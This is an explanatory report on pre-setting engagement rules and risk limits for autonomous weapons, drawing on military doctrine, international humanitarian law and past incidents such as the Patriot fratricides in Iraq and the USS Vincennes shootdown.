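# Setting Risk Limits and Rules of Engagement for Autonomous Weapons Before Their First Use in Combat

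## What does it mean to set engagement rules before first use?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. After a person launches it or switches it on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar emissions. Software or a simpler mechanism compares the readings with a general description of a kind of target, called a target profile, and a match triggers the strike. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, along with some shipboard guns that shoot down incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find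 a target.

The person who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target, an area and a period of time, but not the particular truck or radar that will trigger it. People therefore have to make most of their decisions about the attack before activation. How many of those decisions can governments and commanders make even earlier, before the weapon is first used in combat?

According to the ICRC, armed forces have typically used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians were present, and almost always with an operator watching. That is changing. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024, and a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The Russian operators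 had programmed their drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew with no link to them, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Because autonomous weapons have already killed people, "first use" now has to mean the first combat use of a given new weapon.

### Degrees of autonomy

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, first issued in 2012). A human-supervised autonomous weapon ("operator-supervised" in the directive) is one whose operator can watch it and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. As a rough test, a supervised weapon will fire if the operator does nothing, while a semi-autonomous one will not.

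The test is harder to apply when the operator selects a group. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a proper target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, the directive doesn't make clear whether a person selected those targets.

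Just Security concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on how people choose to use it. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. An army could presumably change the operator's role during a war without building anything new.

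The definitions may change. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the latest directive dropped the word "human" before "operator", though the change seems to matter little, since the same document defines an operator as a person. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), and no new text appears to have come out since. Outside the United States, the broad definition has wide support but no consensus. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that it is too broad to be much use in debate, since it includes landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades.

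Public argument mostly uses a different phrase, "human in the loop", which causes much confusion. The loop is the chain of steps from finding a target to striking it. In the usage that Just Security follows, a human *in* the loop approves each target (roughly, semi-autonomous) and a human *on* the loop watches and can intervene (roughly, human-supervised). An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), instead equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous. It classes a sentry gun as out of the loop because the gun selects and engages targets once it is on, even though a commander can turn it off.

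The disagreement is about where the loop begins and ends. If the loop covers only a single shot, no human is in the loop of that sentry gun, but if it covers the whole operation, from the decision to guard a perimeter to the moment someone shuts the gun down, then practically every weapon ever built has a human in the loop, including landmines. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means little unless the speaker says which decision the human makes, and when.

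### What the law asks for before a launch

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon, and three of its duties matter most here.

*Distinction* means that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. They may not attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, or civilians, except while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. Some objects, such as tanks and military radars, are military by nature. Others are military only while they are used that way, like a civilian truck that an army borrows to carry troops to the front. This matters for a machine with a fixed target profile. In the ICRC's examples, a merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of an enemy submarine, but a truck full of fleeing civilians may well match the profile of a truck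 full of soldiers.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must make this comparison before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable. Both the harm and the advantage can change within hours, as people move in and out of a street or as a radar stops mattering to the battle.

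*Precautions* mean doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive. Because the duty to call off an attack continues while it is under way, the ICRC holds that instructions issued in advance cannot be sufficient precautions on their own.

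States disagree about when an attack starts if the weapon itself determines when to strike. In the ICRC's view, it starts at activation, because that is the last point at which a human can make the legal judgment. On that view, the user must be satisfied before activating the weapon that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. Nobody could make that assessment for a drone that roams a city for a week. It is feasible only with tight limits on targets, place and time. If the ICRC is right, the law already requires much of this rule-setting before every launch, but the user must still keep watching and, where feasible, stop the attack.

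### Law, review, orders and settings

Discussions of "the rules" for autonomous weapons tend to conflate four things. The broadest is international humanitarian law (IHL), which comes from treaties and custom and which no commander can waive. The second is the legal weapons review, in which a state examines whether a new weapon could be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires this review of the states that joined it. The third is rules of engagement (ROE), which are orders from a military or political authority saying when, where and how forces may use force. ROE can be stricter than the law but not more permissive. The fourth is the settings that a crew loads into the machine.

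Suppose a drone circles over enemy territory and dives on air-defence radars. The law protects the radar at a civilian airport unless the enemy uses it for military purposes. Lawyers reviewing the drone ask whether forces could use it lawfully in the conditions they expect, which depends partly on how well its seeker distinguishes military radar signals from civilian ones. The ROE for one campaign might forbid any strike within 30 kilometres of a neutral border because the government fears widening the war. The drone's settings are a list of radar signals, a boundary on a map and a two-hour timer.

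Of these, only the settings operate inside the drone. Lawyers can approve a weapon that a commander later uses unlawfully, and a crew can enter the wrong boundary under sensible ROE. The settings can also become outdated during a flight. If a ceasefire begins at noon, the ROE change at once for every soldier with a radio, but a drone that left at 11:30 with a two-hour timer and no radio link keeps hunting for targets until 13:30.

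Armed forces do have a familiar way of giving permission in advance. Air-defence crews work under one of three standing orders, which The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece, proposes to extend to autonomous weapons:

- *Weapons hold*: fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- *Weapons tight*: fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- *Weapons free*: fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

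The main difference is that the crew may shoot at an unknown aircraft under "free" but not under "tight". Under either order, the law still protects an airliner that nobody has identified as friendly. A commander chooses the order to suit the mission, the threat and the surroundings, and does not have to approve each shot. The American Mind would allow "free" or "tight" for an autonomous weapon attacking warships in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict with little civilian shipping nearby, but would require "hold" in the middle of Tehran, with a human authorising each attack.

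Weapons control orders such as "free" and "hold" are an attractive model for autonomous weapons, partly because the person who gives each order can answer for it, but they suit machines less well than they seem to. A trained crew can be told to fire only at targets that are "positively identified," but for a machine, somebody has to define that phrase as a sensor reading and a cut-off. A commander can also move a crew from "free" to "hold" with one radio call, but can't do the same with a drone that has lost its link.

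### Fixing the rules before there is a record

A pre-committed risk protocol goes further than a standing order. The phrase is a description and not an official military term. It means written limits, stop conditions and consequences, approved before first combat use, with a named authority who alone may change them. For the radar-hunting drone the parts might look like this:

- *Limits*: the drone may attack only the listed radar types, inside the boundary, once per launch. A risk threshold, meaning a stated level of probability or expected harm, bars it from service if it picks the wrong target too often in tests.
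- *Stop conditions*: a lost link ends the mission, and a wrong attack suspends the weapon.
- *Consequences*: after a wrong attack every drone of that type stays on the ground until investigators report.
- *Authority*: one named official can lift the suspension or widen the limits, and the commander who wants the drone back that afternoon cannot.

Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, and otherwise to break off or get further input from an operator. It also directs developers to reduce unintended engagements, which means force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. But it calls for a reduction to "acceptable levels" and gives no figure. A protocol would mainly add the consequences and the lock on changes. Commanders expect to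 revise rules of engagement as a campaign develops, so a protocol must be harder to revise if it is to differ from those rules.

First use matters for two reasons. First, the weapon has no combat record, so whoever approves it relies on tests, which make it look more reliable than it will be in combat. The ICRC points out that hacking, false signals, enemy countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with other weapons are not present to the same degree in peacetime, which makes these weapons inherently less reliable in war. Second, before the fighting starts nobody is losing ships or soldiers because a rule is too strict, so the people setting the limits can weigh a wrong attack against a missed one with some detachment. Both conditions can return during a weapon's life. If a weapon needed senior review, Directive 3000.09 requires a new one when its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected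 countermeasures change substantially. The first battle after such a change could reasonably be treated as another first use.

One reason to set rules early is that someone will end up setting them anyway. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that once jamming cuts a drone off, only the choices people made before launch still count. The American Mind warns that without explicit doctrine, those choices fall to operators and engineers, who must improvise the hardest ones in the moment. Rules that exist before the war also give crews something to train on and investigators a standard for judging conduct. States banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding laser weapons in 1995 before anyone had fielded them, and the ICRC ranks these bans among the most successful cases of humanitarian disarmament. By contrast, states restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but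 most adopted a full ban on anti-personnel mines only in 1997, after the harm was plain.

The argument against setting rules in advance is that war creates situations nobody planned for, and people die when the rules are too rigid. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in one location. He gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. If decades of doctrine and every sensor he had could not prevent that, a list of conditions written in an office years earlier seems to offer little protection. Too much caution also kills, and The American Mind counts American ships and sailors among the losses from restraint when missiles arrive faster than an operator can react. The Defense Department similarly states in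 its directive that minimizing failure does not mean "never engaging targets". Ramos does not conclude that rules are useless. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that in close ground combat a person who is there must make the decision to kill.

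## How have preset engagement rules worked in past weapons?

Armed forces built engagement decisions into weapons long before they contained computers. In May 1943 the United States first used the Mk-24, or "Fido", a torpedo that aircraft dropped near German submarines. Its hydrophones (underwater microphones) picked up the submarine's noise and guided the torpedo towards it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls Fido the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions of this kind. By today's definitions it was semi-autonomous, because an aircrew had chosen the submarine.

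No person chooses which ship a naval mine attacks, and a simple contact mine explodes against any hull that hits it. The American Captor mine, which entered service in 1979, had a much narrower rule. It was anchored in deep water, its sonar filtered out surface ships, and it released a torpedo only when the sonar detected a hostile submarine. CNAS rates the risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects under the sea there and friendly submarines would have known where the minefields were. The sonar's rule helped, but much of the safety came from where the Navy planned to put the mine.

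### Aegis and the Phalanx gun

Aegis, the combat system that connects radar, computers and missiles on many US warships, is a closer precedent for a modern autonomous weapon, because its crew writes the rules and can change them. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a US Navy commander's study for the Naval War College, describes how it works:

1. Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet. Operators turn these into "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules, and enter them at a console. They should update the statements when the ship moves to a region with different threats.
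2. The radar, which can follow more than 100 objects at once, detects something, and the computer opens a *track*, a running record of that object.
3. The computer checks the track against the statements. Their conditions can cover position (range, bearing, altitude), movement (speed, course, how close the object will pass), category (air, surface or underwater), identity, and the reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. IFF is a radio challenge that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically.
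4. If the track appears hostile, the computer calculates an intercept and selects a weapon. In the most automatic setting, it then launches without waiting for anyone.

A hypothetical statement might be "If an air track within 20 miles is closing on the ship at over 600 knots, below 1,000 feet and with no IFF reply, then alert the crew." Changing "alert the crew" to "launch a missile" would make the same conditions trigger an autonomous attack.

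Operators write and load the statements, but the ship's commanding officer decides whether to fire and may delegate some duties to a tactical action officer. An old U.S. Pacific Fleet doctrine for opening fire similarly gave the commanding officer responsibility but told him to delegate authority when time was "all important". The Navy also equips Aegis ships with a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. In normal use a person has to permit each engagement, so Aegis runs as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could run as a human-supervised autonomous one.

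Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found two reasons for this restraint. They believed that a human, specifically the commanding officer, should make any decision to kill. They also didn't trust the system enough, partly because radar near a coast can show objects that aren't there and because they didn't fully understand how the doctrine statements would interact. Such interactions matter to anyone writing engagement rules in advance, because a commander can easily read and approve one if-then rule but may have little idea what thirty will do together.

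Montgomery nonetheless thinks the Navy relies too much on human permission. The study opens with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea whose captain has switched off automatic launching for a peacetime patrol. The crew has under five seconds between the alarm and the first hit. A real missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre every second, so at short range a ship that must wait for permission to fire may be unable to defend itself.

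The Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it with Aegis, Patriot and some loitering munitions as weapons that can, under defined conditions, attack without a person triggering each shot. Phalanx can use simpler rules than Aegis because it covers much less space. Few harmless objects fly fast and straight at a warship from a mile away, but airliners and friendly jets may be within range of Aegis missiles.

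### How Patriot came to fire automatically

Patriot is the US Army's air and missile defence system. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, heard this from a contractor's engineer. In a nuclear war, Safeguard's users could tolerate a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in crowded skies where it was much easier to misidentify an object. Early studies found that its logic handled ambiguous cases poorly, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told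 crews not to use automatic mode.

That restriction did not survive the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles came in too fast for an operator to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scuds. By Hawley's account there were some reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home confident in the machine and went on to cut operators' training and experience. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against this course, and got nowhere. (An Army investigator told him years later that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.)

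Patriot did well against its intended targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none caused damage. Crews held fire on six more Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were likely to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. But Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

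### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. It had just started its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, received no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

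The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British Board of Inquiry. The weapon's software identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

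IFF should have caught the mistake, but it failed in two ways. The battery could send the encrypted challenge, known as Mode 4, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that gave the crew no warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, and the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board suspected that this was why the codes were missing. It also thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. (The Board calls the battery's operation "autonomous", by which it means cut off from headquarters, not automatic.)

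The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have looked reckless to a crew that believed a missile was coming at them.

The crew obeyed their ROE, which allowed them to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. US Central Command's investigation reached the same conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board judged the ROE themselves "not robust enough" to stop a crew from shooting at a misclassified friendly aircraft. In practice, the software's criteria determined what counted as an anti-radiation missile. A lawyer or general reading only the ROE would have seen an ordinary self-defence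 rule.

Requiring human approval did not prevent the error either. Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator had to authorise the shot, and one did. The Army's investigation later criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question".

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, unable to fire, but left the control software in automatic mode. A launcher would therefore fire at any active threat as soon as someone returned it to ready.

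On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, its seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that his last e-mail home listed avoiding American Patriots among his main concerns.

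The official version differs somewhat. Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) that the public summary took more than 20 months to appear. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary found that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but gave no detail. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done as the Army had trained them. Scharre writes that investigators never fully established why the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

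If Hawley is right about the order, the standby rule was a sensible precaution that made a new kind of accident possible. Standby and automatic mode each made sense alone, but combining them changed the meaning of "ready", and the officer giving the order apparently missed this. Commanders had introduced the rule in the middle of a war, within eleven days of the first shootdown, and crews had little chance to practise with it.

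The Defense Science Board drew three lessons from the losses:

- *Identification*: Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". Exercises had shown this repeatedly, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.
- *Shared information*: air-defence systems did not reliably exchange tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- *Operating method*: the Army had set up Patriot for heavy missile attacks, with largely automatic operation and crews who trusted the software. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile that Patriot engaged.

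It recommended more operator control, along with better IFF and safe return corridors for aircraft.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. But about 60 batteries operated alongside 41,000 coalition flights, and the Board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between a Patriot and a friendly aircraft. Errors were extremely rare as a share of those encounters. A commander deciding whether to trust the next launch needs something like the error rate per engagement, while a pilot estimating the danger of one flight past a battery would care more about the rate per encounter.

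After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. In Hawley's view, the order effectively removed Patriot from the fight, and it was lucky that no more missiles came. The order was in effect a stop condition. If commanders had decided before the war how to respond to a mistaken attack, they might have found an option between firing automatically and hardly being able to fire.

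Scharre points out that people recognised the failures and stopped the batteries before they hit more aircraft. The F/A-18 accident was probably a fluke, but the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. A Patriot battery that nobody could stop might have kept hitting friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. A bad rule copied into every battery can fail everywhere at once, whereas soldiers rarely all make the same mistake.

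### The USS Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, an Aegis crew had made nearly the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off and headed in its direction. Aegis correctly tracked the airliner climbing along a commercial route, and the plane was sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported a fighter descending towards the ship. The captain ordered an attack that killed all 290 civilians on board the plane.

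CNAS attributes the disaster to commanders being mentally overloaded by several threats at once, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. That seems plausible, since a doctrine statement barring launches against climbing aircraft with civilian codes would at least have required the crew to override it deliberately. But an enemy who learned of such a rule could climb and send a civilian code too. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* is less favorable to automation, and says that a poor understanding of what the machines could and couldn't do may have contributed to both the Aegis and the Patriot errors.

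The Tornado and airliner shootdowns suggest that adding or removing a person would not by itself prevent misidentification. The Patriot operators accepted a wrong classification, and the Vincennes crew misread data that were largely right. Identification is still difficult. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during operations in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some of them systemic.

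### From defended places to open ground

Advocates of new autonomous weapons often cite this history as precedent. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, uses missile defence, mines and the hunt for critical targets to show that the American military has long let machines carry out part of an attack without direct supervision. The monograph is right about this, so preset engagement rules are not new. It is less clear whether the old rules' safety record predicts how safe new weapons will be, and Deveraux treats missile defence as a separate category.

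Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot are mostly stationed in or around the place they defend, and the speed and direction of an approaching object are strong clues to what it is. A drone searching for military trucks has far fewer clues, since civilian trucks travel at the same speed on the same roads. Aircraft over Iraq also had transponders, flight plans and published return routes, and Patriot still hit two of them. Civilians on the ground have none of these. A truck driver can't answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, so a missing reply doesn't show whether a truck is civilian or military.

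The benefits of automatic fire also differ. The best argument for letting a machine fire first is that a crew that hesitates over a real anti-ship missile may lose the ship. Letting a truck escape usually does the attacker much less harm, and trucks move slowly enough that a person could often check the target if the weapon had a working link. The case for automatic attack over land therefore depends less on the need for speed than on the possibility of jamming, but jamming also cuts off the kind of human supervisor who stopped the Patriots.

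After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small flying weapon meant to hunt for mobile missile launchers. LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. The CBU-105, a cluster weapon that the United States used in Iraq in 2003, scatters 40 submunitions that each find their own armoured vehicle, but over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. The LOCAAS search area was more than 2,000 times larger. With the CBU-105, a person had also already chosen the group of vehicles to attack.

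LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to CNAS, defence leaders judged the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially as the search area or mission length grew. A data link would have let an operator check targets, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

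## What would the rules for an autonomous weapon say?

Rules could have made LOCAAS safer by shrinking its search area, shortening its flight or narrowing its list of targets, but each change would have let more missile launchers escape. Anyone who writes rules for an autonomous weapon faces similar trade-offs.

### The proposals of Work and Deveraux

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, wrote the 2021 CNAS principles. He thought Pentagon policy had too little to say about how a person's decision to use a weapon relates to what the weapon does afterwards. In condensed form, his seven principles are:

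1. A responsible chain of command sets the objectives, rules of engagement and limits for every use.
2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, and switching on an autonomous weapon is such a decision.
3. Responsibility for using force never passes to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are there.
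5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it alone within its authorised limits.
6. An attack that follows from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack meets the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" human judgement. Live supervision is optional.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and must investigate any unintended engagement against noncombatants.

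Letting the weapon finish an attack without human supervision is the contested part. In its defense, Work cites the CBU-105, whose 40 submunitions strike within seconds of release, so approving each attack would take 40 operators. He adds that requiring live supervision in every case could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which are less precise. His argument is strong for submunitions that fall on a tank column someone has just chosen, but weaker for a drone that circles for an hour, because a person then has plenty of time to check the target.

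Deveraux builds on Work's principles in his January 2026 monograph. He complains that Directive 3000.09 uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without explaining what commanders must actually do. His answer has four pillars:

- *Certification*: one organisation, such as the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would own the training and doctrine. Operators would qualify through coursework and simulated missions.
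- *Authority*: policy would state which level of command may release which weapon, and what it must do first.
- *Restrictions*: the Pentagon would set a few general prohibitions, and planners would add limits for each mission.
- *Accountability*: units would report and investigate unintended engagements, and might feed a shared database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation accidents.

The directive mostly covers who approves a weapon's development, while Deveraux's checklist covers the planning after approval. Planners would write down the flight paths, the areas where the weapon may attack and how long it may operate without human contact. They would narrow the permitted targets to suit the weapon and the phase of the operation. They would also state what justifies using an autonomous weapon, such as jammed communications, a lack of air support or a unit in extreme danger. This last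 entry may be the most useful, because planners would have to explain why an ordinary weapon would not be enough.

If a trained and certified staff plans a lawful attack in this way, Deveraux would count the result as appropriate human judgement.

### Eight possible rules

A list of permitted *target types* guards against mistaking a civilian object for a military one, and against striking an object that stopped being military after launch. The ICRC would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The drawback is that an army moving its troops in ordinary pickups would be largely safe from these weapons, as would a hotel full of soldiers or a bridge that an enemy column is about to cross.

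Deveraux accepts that the Pentagon could bar attacks on people and on wheeled vehicles that look civilian. But he thinks permitting only a few distinctive targets would waste much of the weapon's value, and he would rather forbid certain attacks and leave the rest to commanders. The choice matters most when the weapon encounters something nobody thought of, because it would hold fire under a list of permitted targets but might attack under a list of forbidden ones. In one of his scenarios, weapons look for tents with heavy radio emissions as a sign of a command post, though field hospitals also have tents and radios. In another, they may attack any group of three or more vehicles on an enemy supply route, which could include a convoy of refugees.

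The list should also cover where the weapon can recognise its targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition project. Its software was trained on Middle Eastern imagery and was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until its training data included satellite images of Ukraine. ARI wants suppliers to list the environments in which a system has not been certified to work.

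*Area* and *duration* depend on each other. In the 1980s the US Navy fielded an anti-ship Tomahawk missile. According to CNAS, the missile flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A target that can move in any direction at speed *v* for time *t* could be anywhere in a circle of area π*v*²*t*², so doubling the delay quadruples the search area. A missile launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 314 square kilometres after 15 minutes, and within 1,257 after half an hour. A cap on area therefore also limits how old a sighting commanders can act on.

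Short missions leave less time for a bus to arrive or a truce to begin. Area multiplied by time gives a rough measure of exposure, so halving both the flight time and each side of a square search area cuts exposure by seven eighths. However, tighter limits also let a launcher escape by driving over the boundary or hiding until the timer runs out. The easiest case is one the United States described to the UN in 2018, in which the weapon's whole area is a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex. Using the weapon there is much like shelling the complex.

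A limit on the *number of attacks* contains the damage from a bad target profile, which will otherwise lead to the same mistake repeatedly. The Convention on Cluster Munitions already has a similar rule, exempting weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, they carry fewer than ten submunitions and each one is designed to engage a single object. A drone that destroys itself on impact can attack only once, so the limit matters mainly for reusable drones and swarms. The limit reduces the attacker's ability to strike in large numbers, which is the main attraction of cheap drones. A pause after the first few strikes, while someone checks the results, would preserve more of that ability.

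*Release authority* keeps the decision to release a weapon with someone who has legal advice and a view of the wider battle. Higher authorities take longer to answer, and a mobile target may be gone in minutes. Deveraux warns that reserving release for the highest officials would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon. He would let a division or joint task force release weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or even a battalion release less controversial ones. In 2003, some Patriot batteries needed Air Force approval for every shot, which shows how setting the authority too high can disable a weapon.

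*Lost communications* leave a weapon four main options: carry on, wait for the link to return, fly home or self-destruct. As Deveraux reads current policy, a weapon must return or destroy itself if it can't complete its mission within its limits and can't reach an operator. This stops a drone from acting on old orders, but it also lets an enemy with a good jammer defeat the drone without shooting at it. ARI calls communications-denied missions the strongest military case for autonomy, and points out that mistakes are also hardest to stop on those missions. The principle that weapons should become harmless when their users lose control of them dates back at least to 1907, when states applied it to drifting naval mines.

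*Cancellation* is partly a legal duty, as one of the precautions in attack. The ICRC wants users to be able to watch the weapon and switch it off in time, with a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism where they cannot. A data link has the same drawbacks it would have had for LOCAAS, but it can also be militarily useful. Deveraux imagines drones that form a minefield in the air, and a commander could switch the minefield off to let neutral traffic through, then move it elsewhere. But he would let a ground commander drop supervision of a defensive swarm when the unit is close to being overrun, which is when the situation would be most confused.

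*Records* may prevent an error from happening again. In some of Deveraux's scenarios, a weapon strikes deep in enemy territory without anyone on its own side knowing. A drone that explodes destroys its own memory, so it would have to transmit what it found before exploding, which requires a communications link and may reveal its position. Work's principles require an investigation only when an unintended engagement involves noncombatants. A better rule would also cover attacks on friendly troops and mistaken attacks that hurt nobody, because the cause may be the same.

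### Can planning replace judgement about each attack?

Work and Deveraux are comfortable with humans making the important judgements before launch. The ICRC agrees that humans must make most of these judgements by then, but thinks this can work only within very tight limits. It would let machines carry out technical tasks but require people to determine whether an attack is lawful.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that planning cannot finish the job at all. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, breaks the duty to verify a target into four tasks:

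- gathering information about the target
- assessing how reliable the information is
- classifying the target in law
- confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the attacker assessed.

The duty to verify a target applies to the particular object being attacked, not to its category. Before launch, a military staff can establish that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but not that an object a sensor detects forty minutes later is a launcher rather than a lorry. Proportionality raises the same difficulty, because nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm from a strike without knowing where the target is and who is near it.

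Some uses of autonomous weapons leave much more to the machine than others. Sari gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which its manufacturer describes as circling over a set area, comparing radar signals with a stored library and diving on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off. People decide in advance which radars count as military and how close a match must be, and the signal the Harpy detects defines the target. Sari contrasts this with a hypothetical use of the SPICE-250, an Israeli bomb that can recognise targets from images. If it searched for several kinds of vehicle and chose among them, it would rely on learned visual features that only stand in for what matters legally, and it would have to track the chosen vehicle until impact.

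Sari's analysis up to this point seems to support the ICRC, but he rejects its central claim that people must make every legal determination. If they must, and nobody can make the last one before launch, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not believe. Sari concludes that a machine may complete the verification if it can meet the standard the law requires of people. The attacker must still involve a person where this is feasible and would make the result more reliable, other things being equal.

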